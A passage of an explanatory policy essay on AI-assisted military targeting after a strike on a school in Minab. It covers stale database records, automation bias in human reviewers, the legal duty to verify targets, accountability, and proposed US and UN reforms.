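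The experimenters also report that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. But an explanation can make people more willing to approve a target without making the target more likely to be correct. If a system's explanation cited an outdated record in detail, the reviewer might become more confident in a mistaken choice.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on screen. The labels made no significant difference in fairly simple scenes where people trusted their own eyes.

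The Australian participants could see the scene and the cadets could see the aircraft, so both experiments tested whether people would rely on their own information when a machine offered advice. A reviewer who has only the platform's record of a building has no such information. Even cadets who resisted 92 per cent of wrong suggestions might do much worse in that position.

The aircraft experiments also tested only whether people follow wrong advice. They didn't test whether people fail to act because the machine gives no warning, which is closer to how some staff reportedly trusted Maven before the Minab strike.

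Civilian studies suggest that time pressure makes people worse at reviewing AI advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 participants assessed tissue samples with AI advice. Their average reliance on it, measured from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely), rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure led people to use AI advice less appropriately and slightly reduced their accuracy. Both effects are small, but the participants were not under fire and did not have to keep up the Army's target pace all day.

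### People err too

A human reviewer can also reject a correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

*Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay by the retired US general Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, describes an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire, and has seconds to confirm a target that the software has already classified. The essay argues that the final click may be only a ritual in those conditions. It adds that a young soldier could qualify as a tank gunner by correctly telling friend from foe on 80 per cent of vehicle flash cards, while experimental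 algorithms have reached about 98.8 per cent on recognition tasks.

Those figures come from different tests, and recognising a tank is among the easier tasks in targeting. An algorithm that never mistook one vehicle for another would still not detect that a naval building had become a school. But where software does a task better than tired people, requiring a person to confirm every answer could add mistakes as well as remove them.

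Wesley and Poynton would move more of the human judgement earlier, when a commander has time to set the area, the hours, the kind of target and the conditions for calling off an attack. This makes sense for enemy tanks on open ground. Wesley and Poynton accept that systems used in populated areas, or that select people as targets, need the most direct human review. A decision made in advance can also go out of date, as the label on the Minab school did.

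Better software may make its reviewers less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review of experiments, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A better system can still let fewer mistakes through, even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and reviewers catch half its mistakes, 5 per cent of cases end in an uncaught mistake. If it is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and complacent reviewers catch only a tenth of its mistakes, the figure is 1.8 per cent.

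Software can also find conflicts that no person would, because it can compare thousands of old records with new images and business listings overnight, which 29 reviewers could not. If the listings played no part in the original recommendation, this is an independent check even though a machine performs it. The check only helps if a person takes its warning seriously, so distrust of machines can also be dangerous. An officer who distrusts a warning that a target is a school may destroy the school, whereas distrusting a recommendation to strike may only cause a delay.

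### What would help a reviewer

Reviewers, like commanders, need to see each report's source and date. They also need to see where reports disagree, as the divided icon shows for the invented depot. The most important date is when somebody last confirmed the building's use, rather than when somebody last edited its record.

Reviewers could also examine a recent image and write down what they think the building is before the software shows them its label. People in the aircraft experiments likewise answered before they received advice. Working in this order takes longer, but it stops the label from shaping what the reviewer sees in the image.

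Hiding the recommendation until later may matter more than explaining it. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots who saw a recommendation were about six times as likely as those without AI to choose a particular airport without considering its traffic. The sample was small, and the true effect could be anywhere from no difference to nearly forty times as likely. Red highlighting on slightly wet runways still seemed to influence some pilots who saw no recommendation, so the rest of the display needs testing too.

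Reviewers need a real option to refuse a target. Refusing should take no more clicks than approving, and reviewers should also be able to answer "cannot tell". A refusal or a "cannot tell" should send the target to someone with the time and authority to investigate, and the strike should wait until that person has finished. Commanders also have to accept the delay. If they judge reviewers by the number of targets processed, as one Israeli source said happened in his unit, a refusal will count against the reviewer.

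At the hearing in Washington, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards. The same question applies to the reviewer's decisions. With a log of which images and reports the reviewer opened, and for how long, an investigator could tell whether the reviewer checked anything before giving approval.

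A force could also test its reviewers directly. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises in which organisers introduce AI mistakes and watch whether people notice them. In its hypothetical military case, repeated failures might lead the force to require a checklist. Suppose organisers put 50 wrong records into a practice list with no connection to any weapon, and the reviewers reject 15. The force could estimate that its reviewers catch about 30 per cent of such mistakes, or between 19 and 44 per cent allowing for chance. It could then repeat the drill, giving one group more time and another newer images, to see which group catches more.

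## The legal duty to verify and proposals for reform

Armed forces have a legal as well as a practical reason to give reviewers recent images and enough time. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires them to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, though it doesn't mention databases. International lawyers widely treat this duty as binding on the United States too. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), "feasible" means practicable or possible in the circumstances, including the time, information and technical means available.

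### Relying on the official database

A commander can't visit a building in another country before striking it, so they have to rely to some extent on other people's records. Lawyers disagree about how much checking the law requires.

On the stricter view, the commander must assess whether the intelligence is reliable. In the Völkerrechtsblog article, Natali Gbele cites a report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign by the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The tribunal expected commanders to set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) adds that target data must be at least reasonably current. It finds the Minab strike hard to reconcile with "everything feasible", because the building was a fixed site and unclassified satellite images showed the change.

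The Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives more weight to good faith. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) quotes passages that require people who use force to identify lawful targets in good faith from "the information available to them at the time". Under these passages, mistakes that kill civilians do not by themselves show a violation. This is reasonable, because otherwise the law would treat a commander who checked carefully and was deceived like one who never checked. Since 2023 the manual has also directed forces to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. But at Minab the official record indicated that the site was not protected, so the presumption could have saved the school only if somebody had doubted the record.

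Nasu (2025) separates the "operational" application of targeting law, which builds legal duties into training and supervision, from the "adjudicative" application, in which a judge reviews an attack afterward. The good-faith standard suits an officer who has to act quickly and doesn't have the months a judge has to study satellite images.

Neither view settles which information counts as available. The analyst's remark about Minab was in a US government computer system, but the people preparing the target could not see it. Kumar cites commentators who argue that what is feasible depends on rank, so the duty to obtain information can extend to the highest levels of command. A junior officer who trusted the official database may therefore have done everything feasible, while the senior officials who left the systems unconnected for years may not have. Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, France and the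 Netherlands, among others, read the duty as requiring accurate intelligence on protected places before an attack.

Gbele would extend the duty to verify so that a commander must also assess whether an AI-assisted system is reliable. Few commanders could test Maven themselves, but they could ask what it checks. The staff who expected it to flag stale records were apparently mistaken.

### When the record carries a warning

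A warning that a record is old makes it harder for a commander to claim good faith, because they can no longer say the record looked current. But the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike concerned only the records' age, and most old records of military sites are probably still accurate.

In the earlier invented example, about 13 in every 1,000 records that had gone seven years without review described a civilian place as a target. A commander who approves one of these records has a 1.3 per cent chance of striking a civilian place, but approving 100 raises the chance of striking at least one to about 73 per cent if the errors are independent (1 − 0.987^100). The law mostly judges attacks one at a time, and each of these attacks looks fairly safe, even though someone who waives the warnings for a whole list should expect it to contain a mistake.

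The UN fact-finding mission went further and found that the United States had acted recklessly. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said that US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Other accounts describe an old entry for a fixed facility and don't mention a commander. If such intelligence existed, somebody should have verified that too. Gulf News notes that the mission's report is not legally binding.

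### A pace that the force chose

A force's legal duty depends partly on what is feasible in the time available. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues, however, that a party can't create time pressure, including by choosing an AI-enabled method of attack, and then use that pressure to excuse missing precautions.

The best reply is that speed can have military value. Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on operational constraints. If the law required a long review of every target before the first strike, an attacker might have to give up surprise, and the enemy could move its missiles or fire them.

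This reply is strong for a mobile launcher but weak for the building in Minab, which staff could have reviewed weeks before the war. Centcom had a reason to hit the Revolutionary Guard's navy early, because the navy can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. That explains the urgency of striking boats and missiles better than it explains the urgency of striking a building whose use nobody had confirmed for years. The ICRC notes that slowing down, which soldiers call "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

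The duty also continues after the first missile. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target before the later missiles hit the school. One teacher said the second missile arrived within a minute, which would have left almost no time to reassess.

### Who answers for a wrong record?

After a strike like Minab, everyone involved can point to someone else. The DIA can say that Centcom should have checked the label, and Centcom can say that the label came from the DIA. The analyst did record the change. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data, and the commander relied on a target that staff and lawyers had reviewed.

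Just Security argues that the duty to verify falls on targeting officers, lawyers and the commander as well as the DIA. It also points out that a legal review based on the DIA's old label would not have found the error. Palantir is more involved than its statement suggests. According to the Los Angeles Times, some of its employees work inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running. If any of them knew that staff expected Maven to catch old records, the terms of the contract would be a weaker defense for the company.

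Errors shared by many people are hard to prosecute. Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge, and according to Just Security, even gross negligence falls short. Kumar argues that recklessness can be enough. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. More than 100 US-based international law experts said in April 2026 that the Minab strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. The US military generally takes "wilfully" to mean "deliberately", and used similar reasoning to conclude that the Kunduz hospital attack was not a war crime.

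Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that they intended to hit a school. But the offence doesn't cover Palantir's employees or the DIA's civilian staff, and prosecutors would first need to establish whose job it was to correct the record, which is still unclear for Minab.

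### Does state responsibility close the gap?

A state is legally responsible for what all its armed forces and agencies do. The families in Minab would not need to prove which office failed, because the United States is responsible for the DIA's label, the analyst's remark and Centcom's order. Kumar explains that a government that violates the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation.

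This solves the problem of finding the right person, but the families would still have to show that the United States broke the law. If an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation, as the Pentagon's manual suggests, the state may owe them nothing. Somebody also has to enforce the claim. The United States has usually made payments without admitting fault, and it rejected the UN mission's findings. Compensation alone also doesn't give any particular office a reason to update its records.

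The *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, takes the opposite approach. It would require the Pentagon to identify an accountable commander for each covered engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. The commander could no longer blame the software and would have good reason to ask how old the data were. But the commander is at the end of the process and may be the person least able to discover that a label is wrong. It would be fairer to also name the person who last confirmed what the building was for. The official database already assigns each facility record to a responsible organisation, though not to a person.

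### Why targeting software may escape legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to examine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. A new missile clearly needs this review, but a program that recommends where to send the missile may not get one because it doesn't apply force itself. Gbele notes that lawyers still debate whether decision-support software is a "means or method". The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the same question arises when it reviews weapons under its own policy.

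Drawing on reported Israeli practice, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision-support software increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and may limit human involvement in decisions that matter legally. They therefore dispute the assumption that such systems merely assist people. On this view, there is as much reason to review a program that might put the wrong building on a target list as a guidance system that might send a missile to the wrong building.

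Another reason, according to Human Rights Watch, is that a force can't comply with the law unless it can anticipate how its methods will perform. Legal review is one way for it to find out before using them on people. Test data from one war may also be a poor guide to another, as Maven's loss of accuracy in the Philippines showed.

The objections are mostly practical. If every tool that influences a strike counts as a method of warfare, lawyers might have to review maps, spreadsheets and email. Software also changes quickly, so an approval could soon be out of date. Maven's developers revised an early version every 90 days. A review might also achieve little, because almost any database can be used lawfully, and a general review of Maven would not have revealed an individual wrong label.

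A narrower rule could avoid much of this by covering only software that labels, ranks or recommends targets, and requiring a new review whenever those functions change. Reviewers could test whether the system shows how old a record is and what happens when two sources conflict. They could also ask users what they think the software checks, which might have exposed the misunderstanding at Centcom.

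### What each proposal would fix

Many of the practical proposals address different faults.

| Proposal | Fault it addresses | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Linked databases | Targeting staff can't see a correction in another system | Someone must sort thousands of minor remarks, and secrecy rules limit sharing |
| Review dates that block approval | Commanders set aside warnings | Lawful targets may be unavailable when a war starts |
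| Automated checks against public maps | A label is wrong and nobody has noticed | False alarms, and enemies can post false listings |
| Logs of AI use | Investigators can't tell what the software did | No help until after a strike |
| Independent civilian-protection staff | Nobody has the job of looking for civilians | Pay, delay, and commanders who leave them out |

Linked databases would have helped at Minab if the analyst's note was clear. Automated checks don't depend on that note, since the school was in public listings. Suppose 13 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian places, and the software flags 80 per cent of them along with 10 per cent of the others. Staff would get about 109 alerts, and only about ten would be correct. At an hour each, ten people could examine them all in one 12-hour shift. The software would still miss about three civilian places. The benefit is large for the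 little staff time required, but Just Security argues that AI for civilian protection remains underfunded.

But links and automated checks both produce warnings, and commanders reportedly ignored the warnings they already had. A review date that blocks approval is harder to ignore. The software would not move a target forward until someone had confirmed its use within, say, the past 90 days. In an emergency, a senior officer could override the block by signing a written reason. Staff under pressure might simply renew the date without looking, so they should have to record which image they examined and when a satellite took it. If commanders override the block for hundreds of targets at once, the rule will have failed, but there will still be a record of who did it.

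Logs are worth keeping even though they don't prevent mistakes when they happen. According to Oliverio, Joseph Chapa told Congress that complex systems can make it hard to reconstruct how a recommendation arose. A log would need to preserve the data and software version from that time, which takes storage and creates a sensitive archive that an enemy could steal.

Civilian-protection staff can notice things nobody thought to program into a data system, such as a market that opens only on Thursdays. To be independent, they would need to report to someone other than the commander whose targets they question, and have the authority to pause a strike. Commanders might object that people who don't answer for losing a battle will be too cautious. A time limit on each pause, after which a more senior officer must decide, would partly answer that objection.

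The ICRC makes recommendations for the design of decision-support systems more generally. It wants users to be able to understand and challenge a system's output, compare it with another source, and have enough time to think. These conditions are sensible, but the ICRC doesn't specify how much time is enough or how recent the other source must be.

### The moratorium and the UN talks

Human Rights Watch called in June 2026 for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had safeguards in place, including reliable and lawfully gathered data, explainable and traceable systems, and a speed and scale of operations that people can mentally keep up with. The group also wants states to disclose immediately how they use AI in attacks.

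A moratorium would address the pace of targeting more directly than any of the technical proposals, but it would not have corrected the wrong label for the Minab school in the database. Depending on how states read "basis for targeting decisions", it might also discourage software that warns of a school. A government at war is unlikely to give up a tool it thinks its enemy will keep, and outsiders would struggle to verify that it had stopped using software on a classified network.

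In resolution 80/58, the UN General Assembly called for informal exchanges in Geneva, and Human Rights Watch prepared its proposal for them. The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and software that only advises people doesn't fit easily into them. States have adopted several political declarations on military AI, but Human Rights Watch complains that these use abstract language about "responsibility" and risk obscuring existing duties.

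In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) set out three options for states. States could add decision-support systems to the existing efforts on autonomous weapons, start a new process, or take no specific approach. The existing talks have relevant expertise, but a bigger agenda could slow them down. A new process could focus on databases and recommendations but might take years to produce anything. Taking no specific approach would require the fewest resources and leave states to apply the current law as they understand it.

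Blanchard and Bruun think there are good grounds for any of these options and that the choice depends on political will. They recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process, use what they have learned from debates on autonomous weapons, and commission research on the questions those debates have neglected. This modest advice would not correct any target records, but it could lead to useful common standards, for example on showing the date and source of every label.

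### Legislation in the United States

In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The proposals for fiscal year 2027 would go further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House draft would require guidelines for AI that supports or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force, including target development and weaponeering. These guidelines would cover much of the software that rules on autonomous weapons leave out.

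The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the NDAA on 10 June. The draft stresses human judgement and responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would also create a repository of incidents in which AI systems fail, according to *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco). An incident like Minab might be left out if the Pentagon decided that the data had failed and the software had worked.

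A separate Senate bill, described by Small Wars Journal, would require that a designated person be able to override the system in practice whenever AI supports lethal targeting. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the recent Senate proposals but see important gaps in their protections for civilians. A rule that applies only when AI is used may not cover an old entry that people typed into a database, so review dates would need to apply to every target record.

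None of the fiscal 2027 provisions had become law by mid-November. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (2026). If the bills expire in January, the Senate provisions may return, because they largely follow language by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig.

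Passing a law may not be enough, since federal law already requires the Pentagon to operate the Civilian Protection Center, and the center still shrank to a handful of staff. More than 40 senators wrote to Hegseth in March asking whether AI had helped choose the targets and whether a no-strike list existed before the war. Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026) reports that they got no substantive answer. War on the Rocks argues that Congress will have to use its control of funding, as well as hearings, to make the Pentagon comply. Congress could, for instance, withhold part of Maven's budget until the Pentagon shows that every target record includes the date someone last checked what the building was used for.
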